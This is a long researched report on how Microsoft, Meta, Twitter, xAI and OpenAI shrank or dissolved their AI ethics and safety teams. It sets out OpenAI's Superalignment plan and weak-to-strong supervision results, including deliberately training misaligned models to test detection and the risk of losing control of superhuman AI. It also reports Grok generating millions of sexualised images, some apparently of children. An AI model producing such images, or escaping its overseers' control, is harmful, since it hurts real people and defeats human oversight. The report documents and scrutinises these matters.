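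### From 30 people to none

The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after the reorganisation of October 2022. In the leaked recording of the meeting that followed, John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, described the pressure to ship OpenAI's models as "very very high" and said it came from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Platformer reported that he gave this pressure as the reason for moving much of the team elsewhere.

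Montgomery assured staff that the team would survive but said it was "evolving", by which he meant that its "central hub" would hand over some of its abilities and responsibilities to the product teams. This was a fair description of the change. The members who stayed said there were too few of them to carry out their plans, and Microsoft laid them off on 6 March 2023, about five months after his assurance.

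Platformer reported the team's end as part of the 10,000 job cuts Microsoft was making across the company at the time. The layoffs may well explain why Microsoft dismissed the last seven people after finding other jobs for most of their colleagues, but the decision to break up the team came first. The team had lost most of its members before the layoffs, and in the recording Montgomery talked about speed, not saving money. Cutting seven salaries would also have made almost no difference to layoffs of that size.

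Microsoft had commercial reasons to hurry. By March 2023 it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Members of the team said they generally tried to support product development, but that executives lost interest in their long-term thinking as competition intensified.

Still, Montgomery's wish for speed doesn't prove that he wanted less scrutiny. Ethics specialists inside a product team can save time by finding problems early, when they are easier to fix. But they also answer to the manager with the deadline, who can save time by overruling them. The published parts of the recording don't show which of these he expected.

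The timing is harder to defend, because Microsoft broke up the team just as it began to release products for which it had few rules. The team was used to working without them, and one former member said that part of the job was to create rules "in areas where there were none". In October 2022, generative AI was largely such an area. Microsoft had its general Standard, but according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), it did not formalise a set of requirements for generative AI until 2023.

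### The Bing Image Creator memo

One of those products was Bing Image Creator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E model. Microsoft launched it in a handful of countries in October 2022, the same month it cut the team. Earlier that year, the ethics and society team had written a memo on the risks, and Platformer quoted it at length.

The team had found in testing that a user needed only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, to get images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". It predicted that artists would complain, the public would side with them and Microsoft's brand would suffer. This was a shrewd argument, because even a product manager who felt no duty to illustrators would worry about bad publicity. In the memo, the team also criticised OpenAI's new terms, which gave users "full ownership rights" over the images they made. It wrote that it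 was "ethically suspect" to suggest that a user owned an image if the software had reproduced someone else's work. It added that few artists had probably agreed to let developers train models on their work.

According to Platformer, the safeguards proposed in the memo included the block on living artists' names and a marketplace for artists' own work, which would appear when someone searched for their names. Employees said Microsoft had adopted neither before the launch. Microsoft maintained that it had modified the tool by then and said the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team.

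Both accounts may be accurate, because the employees named two measures they said were missing, while Microsoft said it had made other changes, which it did not specify in the reply that Platformer reported. An outsider can check the employees' claim by typing in an artist's name, but would need to know what the tool was like before to check Microsoft's. The memo seems to have had some effect if Microsoft's statement is true, but the team did not get the protection for artists that it had asked for.

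Microsoft did offer a weaker form of the first safeguard. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* quoted the tool's help page, under which living artists could "report their name to us for limiting the creation of images" associated with that name. The memo had proposed that the tool refuse prompts naming living artists from the start. Under Microsoft's version, artists had to know the tool existed, find the page and make a request, and the company promised only to limit the images. This may have been one of the changes Microsoft had in mind when it replied to Platformer.

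Blocking the names of all living artists would have required a list of them, many of whom share their names with other people, and users could have got round the block by describing a style without naming anyone. But Microsoft did block the name of Disney, a single famous company that is much easier to protect than thousands of painters and has more legal resources. After people used Bing Image Creator to make film posters of their pets with a realistic Disney logo, Microsoft temporarily stopped the tool from accepting the word "Disney", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tweaks Bing AI tool amid concerns over Disney logo misuse*. It later allowed the word again with modifications.

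By August 2026 the offer to living artists no longer appeared in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for the tool, although the company may still honour such requests. Users must own or have the right to use any pictures they upload, but that rule doesn't stop them from asking for a new image in a painter's style. Bing Image Creator now also runs on Microsoft's own image models. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft lists explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks that the developers of two of these models, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, set out to address. The list does not include the imitation of living artists, which the memo had treated as serious enough to fix before launch.

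### Crampton's defence

Crampton answered the criticism in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023). She called the closure a "hard decision" that affected seven people and said the team's early work had been important. She mainly argued that "a single team or a single discipline" could not achieve what the company wanted. Microsoft had instead copied how it handled privacy, security and accessibility, with senior leaders responsible for the work in each main business group and a network of champs below them. She did not mention the layoffs and described the previous year's changes as investing in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and moving ethics and society staff into user research and design teams.

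Part of this argument is strong, because thirty people could never have worked closely on every AI product at Microsoft. If the team at its largest had handled all the company's pre-release reviews in the year to June 2026, each member would have had more than 80. Specialists who work with a design team every day also learn things about the product that a visitor would miss.

But Microsoft had never relied on a single team. In January 2021, when ethics and society was still running, it already had the Office, Aether, the engineering group and the champs. Crampton made a good case for having staff in the product groups, but that alone does not justify closing a central team that helped them. She also did not say how many people on the Azure OpenAI team worked on responsible AI, so the size of that investment is unclear.

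The current structure gives most of the responsibility to executives. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, a corporate vice president in each group is accountable for following the rules, while a division lead and senior champs do the daily work. These vice presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott. Montgomery had told the ethics and society team that Scott was one of the two executives demanding speed. Scott has the authority to make a product group obey the rules, which the team never had, but he also has reasons to want the product released. Crampton's office is somewhat better protected, because she reported to Smith when she wrote her defence.

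### What the staff numbers show

Crampton also said that nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI in May 2023, 129 of them full time. For the rest, it was a core part of a broader job. A year later the company put the total at over 400. Gizmodo's *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year* dated the growth to the second half of 2023, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) added that more than half of the group was full time by then.

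The full-time figure is more impressive. More than half of 400 is over 200 people, so Microsoft had added at least 70 full-time staff in about a year, ten times as many as it laid off from ethics and society. That increase is evidence against the claim that the company simply abandoned responsible AI in 2023. However, some of the additions were existing employees, and a company can raise this figure by changing people's duties without hiring anyone.

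Crampton's total also combines very different jobs in policy, engineering, research and sales. A salesperson who knows when to report a sensitive request is useful, but does not redesign an image generator. *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, estimated that the 400 people, many of them part time, were equivalent to about 300 full-time employees, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. That percentage depends on a guess about part-time hours and an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees, and nobody has established what the right share would be. Microsoft did not update the headcount in its 2026 report.

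### What the review numbers show

Microsoft reviews more sensitive uses of AI than it used to. The Office handled just over 200 cases in the 18 months to January 2021, or about 11 a month. From July 2025 to June 2026 it handled more than 450, or about 38 a month. It has handled more than 1,900 since 2019. The rise shows that staff use the process, but not that the process has become stricter, because Microsoft now builds far more AI. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, and nearly 30% were custom projects for customers.

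The larger figure, for product reviews, is harder to interpret. Microsoft writes in one passage of the 2026 report that it "assessed" nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, and in another that teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance from experts". Employees answer a short set of factual questions about their product, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This is a sensible way to handle so many launches, but the figure counts every review equally, though some may have involved months of testing and others little more than a form.

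The report does include some outcomes in its case studies. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a sensitive-use review. It now needs the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions, and it refuses to assess an individual employee's performance. Another sensitive-use review covered Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own health records. The reviewers and the product team worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without knowing enough about the user, so the developers had it favour credible medical sources and ask follow-up questions. Microsoft first released it only to selected adults in the United States. Tests of MAI-Image-1 showed that it might add children to a scene unprompted. Its developers made the filter more sensitive, although this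 meant blocking some harmless pictures.

These are real safeguards, and the last one made the product slightly worse for some users, which is a good sign that safety mattered. But Microsoft chose the examples, and it released the product in every one. The case studies also don't separate what the reviewers demanded from what the developers would have done anyway. For example, a team building a medical chatbot would probably have used reliable sources without a review.

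Microsoft refuses some projects. It bars its staff from deploying another company's AI application for any purpose on a list of restricted uses, and it refused to provide face recognition for police traffic stops. The 2026 report does not show how many of the 450 cases ended in approval, changes or refusal. Publishing those figures would give a much better idea of how often the company refuses projects. The figures would still omit ideas that designers changed or dropped before anyone submitted them for review, and the ethics and society team did much of its work at that stage.

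## Meta, Twitter and xAI, 2022 to 2026

Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team, which advised on the social effects of its products in general, and fourteen months later its Responsible AI team, which worked on the models inside those products. Twitter laid off its ethics researchers in November 2022, a few weeks after Microsoft first cut its ethics and society team. xAI, founded by Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, never built a large safety team, and by February 2026 the few people known to lead its safety work had left.

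### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Facebook seems to have set up its Responsible Innovation team after the 2016 US presidential election, according to PC Gamer. The team had a little over 20 members, including engineers and ethicists, who looked for possible harms in new products and changes to existing ones. For example, they advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential partners by race. Like Microsoft's ethics and society team, they could probably advise product managers but not overrule them.

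The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company was still "committed to the team's goals", a statement that Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* repeated. The spokesperson also argued that issue-specific teams would use the resources better, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta Dissolves its "Responsible Innovation Team"* (2022). APH Networks' *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram* noted that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company, but that Meta did not guarantee them jobs.

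Fortune (2022) treated the decision as part of Meta's cost-cutting while its share price and profits were falling. Cost was probably not the whole reason, because Meta saved very little if it kept most of the roughly 20 people, compared with laying off 11,000, as it did two months later. The spokesperson's argument has some merit, since a child safety specialist will usually know more about child safety than a general adviser. But a general adviser can spot problems that no one is responsible for yet, such as a race filter on a dating service, which specialists have less reason to look for.

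### Responsible AI joins the product groups

Meta, then called Facebook, set up its Responsible AI team in 2019. The team looked for faults, such as bias, in the models the company used to rank and moderate posts. In March 2021, Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that Facebook's leaders had narrowed the team's work to bias, leaving aside whether the same models spread misinformation and polarised users. Hao argued that reducing bias did not threaten the company's growth, but changing what its models promoted might. Facebook had other staff working on misinformation, so the team's narrow remit did not necessarily mean the company neglected the problem.

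The team was also weak by the time Meta broke it up in November 2023. Business Insider reported that October that a restructuring and layoffs earlier in the year had left "a shell of a team". The team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could implement a project. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* also mentions the earlier layoffs. Without a headcount, it is hard to judge how much of the team remained.

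Most of the remaining members joined the generative AI product group Meta had formed in February 2023, and the others went to its AI infrastructure division. In a response quoted by Verdict, Meta said it continued to "prioritise and invest in" safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would still support such work across the company.

The move had much the same advantages and risks as Microsoft's shift to embedded staff. The specialists no longer had to negotiate as outsiders, but they lost a leader of their own who could take objections to someone above their new managers.

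Later reorganisations make it hard to trace the people who moved. In May 2025 Meta split its AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). In October it cut 600 jobs from Superintelligence Labs, an AI division it had set up since May.

### Automated risk reviews

Meta had a separate product risk review, in which reviewers had for years assessed whether new features might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread toxic content. In March 2025 the company announced internally that it would automate most of these assessments. It aimed to automate 90% of them and began introducing the system in April and May, according to heise online's *Internal documents*.

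NPR obtained documents describing the new process, and OPB also ran its report as *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system immediately returns a decision that lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself then checks that it has met them before launching. People can still review high-risk projects, but no longer do so by default. The European Union is an exception because its rules require more oversight, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*.

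Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used "human expertise" for "novel and complex issues", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts can be true if Meta had not yet decided whether to automate the sensitive areas. Even for routine projects, though, the system depends on what the product team writes in the questionnaire, so it can miss risks the team hasn't noticed. Microsoft also sorts its releases with a questionnaire but requires staff to refer sensitive uses to a central office.

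EMARKETER also cited a report in The Information that Meta's privacy teams might lose the authority to delay launches. That would be a bigger change than the automation, because the teams could then only advise.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, told staff in a memo that the company needed fewer people in some areas because technology could now handle many routine decisions. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the memo and the cuts, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. Protti did not say how many jobs were cut, but Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100. The cuts affected managers of product risk programmes and a shared services team, among others, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division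 as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. They came in the same week as the 600 layoffs in Superintelligence Labs, according to Shibu (2025), *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*.

Protti himself linked the job cuts to automation, but no comparable evidence links either change to the breakup of the Responsible AI team in 2023. Meta announced the automated reviews sixteen months later, and the reviewers belonged to a different part of the company. Only the move of responsible-AI specialists into product and infrastructure groups follows directly from the breakup. The breakup may also have scattered people who would have objected to letting software judge AI safety, but by Business Insider's account they had little power to prevent it.

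The cuts also do not show who tests Meta's AI models for safety in 2026, because Protti was cutting product reviewers and compliance staff. His memo does not identify the testers or say whether any of them came from Responsible AI.

### Twitter's studies of its own algorithms

Engineering director Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's ethics team, called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META). Unlike the teams at Facebook's parent company, Meta, it was best known for publishing unflattering research on its own company's products, mainly two studies from 2021.

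One was about how Twitter cropped photos. Users had complained in 2020 that when Twitter trimmed photos to fit the timeline, it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. A model trained on records of where people look in pictures predicted the most eye-catching point in each photo, and Twitter cropped around it. Twitter researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra tested the complaint by randomly joining photos of celebrities of different races and genders and recording which person the model chose.

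Parity would mean that the model chose each of two groups half the time. The researchers found an 8% difference from parity in favour of women over men, and a 4% difference in favour of white people over Black people. The racial gap was 7% among women and 2% among men. The researchers also checked a complaint that the model cropped photos to women's bodies. In about 3% of images in each group, it centred the crop on something other than the head, typically a detail such as the number on a sports shirt.

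These gaps were fairly small, but Twitter responded in May 2021 by starting to show most photos in full on phones. Chowdhury wrote that people, not an algorithm, should decide how to crop a picture. Her team then held a contest for outsiders to look for further bias in the cropping model, which Gizmodo called the first contest of its kind.

The other study tested whether Twitter's ranking of posts favoured some politicians over others. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it randomly chose about 1% of users to keep seeing posts in reverse chronological order. Ferenc Huszár, Luca Belli and four colleagues compared this group with users who had the ranked timeline, nearly two million accounts in all. They measured how much ranking increased the reach of posts by elected politicians in seven countries between April and August 2020.

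In every country except Germany, ranking helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada it increased the reach of Liberal politicians' posts by 43% and of Conservatives' by 167%. The British figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. Because Twitter had assigned users at random, the researchers could be confident that ranking caused the difference, but they could not say why. Parties may, for instance, have written different kinds of posts, and the model may have given more reach to those that drew more reactions.

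Chowdhury told Wired that management had put the team's work on hold because of the coming sale of Twitter to Musk. "We were told, in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat," she said, in a remark repeated by Analytics Insight. Musk completed the purchase in late October 2022, and layoffs began about a week later. VentureBeat reported that the layoffs eliminated the whole team, though Kristian Lum, one of its researchers, said that one person had kept their job.

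In comments later published by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), a Harvard research centre where she was a fellow, Chowdhury said that many people saw ethics teams as part of a "woke liberal agenda" and did not see their work as science. Her team's record counters that view, since its best-known political finding was that Twitter gave conservatives an advantage. The layoffs covered about half of Twitter's staff, so they don't prove that Musk objected to this research in particular, but they removed virtually all of her team, a much larger share than average.

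X, formerly Twitter, does not appear to have published a comparable study by its own staff since. It released much of its recommendation code in March 2023, so programmers can read how the system combines its predictions, but they can't calculate which party gains without the data. Outside researchers have continued some of the work. Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited about 800 users in February 2023, compared their ranked timelines with chronological ones, and found that ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents. They had to find volunteers and collect the posts themselves, whereas Twitter's researchers could use an experiment that had been running for years.

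### Who was responsible for safety at xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its chatbot, Grok, is available on X and in its own app. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety testing, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Verge, xAI published a model card more than a month later. In August xAI (2025) also published a Risk Management Framework, which covered malicious use of its models and loss of control over them.

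For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. A small group of senior staff shared responsibility for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

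Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* identified the three as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. In his farewell message, Mu listed the company's first risk framework and first model cards among his team's achievements. Some later accounts date these departures to February 2026, when two of xAI's founders left, but the Post's date of early December is more reliable.

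One of those founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety. He left on 10 February, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). Ba was therefore the most senior person known to be responsible for safety, but how seriously he took it is disputed. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba ignored this and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety. No court has tested these claims, and xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to them.

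The December departures came shortly before a major public failure at xAI. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok.

xAI had loosened its rules months before the scandal, so the departures do not fully explain it. The company had originally told staff to skip sexual material when labelling data so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that policy by the summer of 2025. One worker estimated that Grok was already complying with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers about the image tools and struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Even a small safety team with a known leader could have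 received the warnings, although it might not have been able to act on them.

On 11 February, the day after Ba left, Musk announced a new structure with four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, images and video, and a project called Macrohard to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Field found no safety team on the chart Musk published (*What’s behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, 2026).

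A former employee told Field that xAI had let the safety team go, leaving little review beyond basic filters for material such as child abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," he said. Another said that for a long time engineers released changes with no human review. Both were anonymous and had already left, so their accounts are better evidence of how xAI worked before the restructuring than after it. The company may have dismissed its safety staff, as Field's source said, or they may have resigned, as the December announcements suggest.

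Musk answered the criticism on X, writing that "everyone's job is safety" and that safety was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest cars and rockets. The blogger Zvi, whose post had prompted the reply, pointed out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that SpaceX does have a flight safety team. He agreed that everyone should take responsibility for safety but thought a company still needs people whose main job it is. Musk had a point that a department without power is of little use, but he did not say who at xAI would run the tests or have the authority to delay a release.

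xAI has continued to do safety testing. After the image scandal, the company advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build models that detect abuse and threats to children. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published two months after the restructuring, reports tests for malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The company issued a new safety framework in June. In September SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with new safeguards and said the model had set records on two tests of how well it blocks dangerous requests about biology and hacking (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

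These publications are evidence that xAI does some safety work, but much weaker evidence about who can stop a release. One of Field's sources said that xAI made many of its release decisions in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. If it still works this way, Musk has final responsibility for safety, as he probably did when Ba and Mu were there.

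## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

xAI promised little about its safety staff, but OpenAI made a very large promise about its own. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, gave itself four years to learn how to control AI systems more capable than people, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem. Ten months later both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI dissolved it.

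### The four-year plan

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* said that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system. At the time, developers steered chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The method works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and nobody could reliably judge a million lines of intricate code written by a system smarter than they are.

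OpenAI planned for its staff to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to have it align more capable systems. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study how a model applies what people have taught it to tasks people cannot check. To find out whether the training had worked, they would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. This test was very important because an untrustworthy automated researcher would be worse than none.

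Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research. Most of Leike's earlier team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Superalignment therefore built largely on an existing team, and the main additions were a leader with a seat on OpenAI's board and a public commitment of company compute.

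### What the 20% could mean

Alignment researchers can try some ideas on small models, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so they also need to train and test large ones. Training misaligned models on purpose takes still more compute, and so does using one AI system to check another. OpenAI's plan would have needed the most compute at the end, when the automated researcher was running at scale. The company could also use the same chips to train its next commercial model or answer customers' questions, so others in the company could see that they lost computing time whenever Superalignment used the chips.

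OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to alignment. This was a share of what it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought afterwards. If that was 100 units, OpenAI would have to devote 20 units to alignment by July 2027. Spread evenly, that is 5 units a year, or 2.5% of the total in a year when the whole company used 200 units. Many people understood the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be far more for a company growing so fast. Even on the narrow reading it was a serious commitment, and Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

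OpenAI also didn't specify when the team would get the compute. One person familiar with the team said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20% figure (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team might get 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. The schedule matters to researchers because a team that has to wait until the fourth year for its compute can't use early results to decide what to try next.

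The announcement also left unclear who would receive the compute. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI said the compute was for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team's main experiment was about how humans could supervise a machine more capable than they are. No superhuman model existed to test, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to supervise a large one. The small model stood in for future human supervisors.

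The researchers first trained a small model on a task using correct answers, which made it a competent but fallible supervisor. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers and called its performance the large model's ceiling.

The large model might simply learn to copy its teacher, mistakes and all. But it has already learned a great deal from reading huge amounts of text, and may need the labels only to work out which task it should do. If so, it could give right answers where the teacher was wrong. The team measured this with the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

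PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong model trained on its labels answers 72%, and the same model trained on correct labels would answer 80%. The strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 would mean it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

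PGR does not show the size of the gap. Accuracies of 60, 60.6 and 61 would also give 0.6, although the strong model would barely have improved on its supervisor. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct answers, which researchers have for today's test questions but would not have for work that no human can judge.

### Good results on language, poor ones on preferences

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing in its initial training as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on chess puzzles, on 22 language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, and on the private human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

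The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every case. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. The researchers then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answer, including when it disagreed with the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The change didn't help in every case, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

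Chess was harder. The strong models learned almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, though students recovered over 40% of the gap in some cases where the two models were close in size. Larger students recovered less of it, which is a bad sign for supervising systems far above human level. The team got better results by training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. Many researchers hope to reach superhuman systems safely this way, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference data.

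The preference data matters most for alignment, because developers use it to train the "reward model" that scores a chatbot's answers during RLHF. On this data, the strong models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the conversations, without the human ratings, improved the figure by about 10–20%. To reach 30–40%, Burns and colleagues also had to stop training at the best moment, which they could identify only by looking at the correct answers, a step they called cheating. They concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without improvements.

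Early stopping helped because a student that trains for too long starts to learn its teacher's errors. Larger students copied those errors less often than smaller ones, which is encouraging but may not hold with human teachers. A language model has read relatively little that would teach it to imitate a smaller model's mistakes, but it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may become very good at predicting what a person would wrongly approve. The test tasks were also within human ability, so the models had probably seen similar questions and answers in their training text. A superhuman skill might be harder to bring out. The paper discusses both problems and warns that they may make its results too optimistic.

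The team published its code, and researchers elsewhere soon tested the idea further. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used OpenAI's own vision benchmark, in which an old image-recognition model teaches a newer one, and found that the student recovered steadily less as the gap in ability widened. This resembles the chess result more than the language one. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on the student's performance, which depend heavily on how accurate the teacher is and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Here too, the student must not train for too long. Nobody has shown that the method would work with people teaching a superhuman system, but the experiment gave researchers an inexpensive way to test ideas about a problem they could previously discuss mostly in theory.

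### From the board crisis to the resignations

By the time the paper came out in December 2023, the team had in practice lost Sutskever, one of its leaders. In November OpenAI's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever had helped prepare the case against him, in a document that ran to 52 pages according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He voted for the dismissal and told Altman himself. When most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and the company soon reinstated Altman.

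Sutskever left the board and never returned to work at OpenAI, though he formally remained an employee until May. According to some reports, he led the team remotely in those months, but Kahn's sources said that he had no access to its work and did not direct it. They also described him as the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. Leike was a respected researcher, but he was not a founder or board member of OpenAI.

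Several people who worked on long-term safety left early in 2024. William Saunders, a Superalignment researcher, resigned in February. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Cullen O'Keefe went to the Institute for Law & AI, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a list of the departures.

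Also in April, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two of the team's researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Both had worked on the weak-to-strong paper. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had sent to outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He believed OpenAI's real reason for firing him was a memo in which he had told the board that the company's security was poor. The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The team's leaders left a month later.

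Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. Leike resigned within hours and explained why on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for a long time, until they reached "a breaking point". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also thought the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI", according to a Verge report copied on TechYes. OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had disbanded the team. It told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other groups.

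Sutskever's reasons for leaving are much less clear. In his parting statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and he praised its leaders, including Altman. When Elon Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He plainly distrusted Altman, but that doesn't show that he resigned over how the team was treated. Leike's statement is much better evidence on that point.

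### Altman and Brockman's reply

Altman first replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", as quoted in Manila Bulletin's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has taken a backseat*. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then published a longer answer calling for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They denied that OpenAI was rushing products out. If a model had not met the company's safety bar, they wrote, "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

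This was partly a disagreement about method. Altman and Brockman wanted safety researchers to learn mainly from the models OpenAI was building and releasing. There is a good case for that, since researchers who plan for a system that doesn't exist can easily study the wrong problem. But Superalignment already ran experiments on existing models. Its best-known paper reported one on GPT-4, and the team had asked for compute to run more. In the passages that reporters quoted, Altman and Brockman did not answer Leike's complaint that he could not get enough compute.

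### Did OpenAI keep the pledge?

A few days after the break-up, six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Managers reviewed each team's allocation every quarter. Between reviews, teams could request extra "flex" compute, but the company's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team of these refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions, and OpenAI did not comment.

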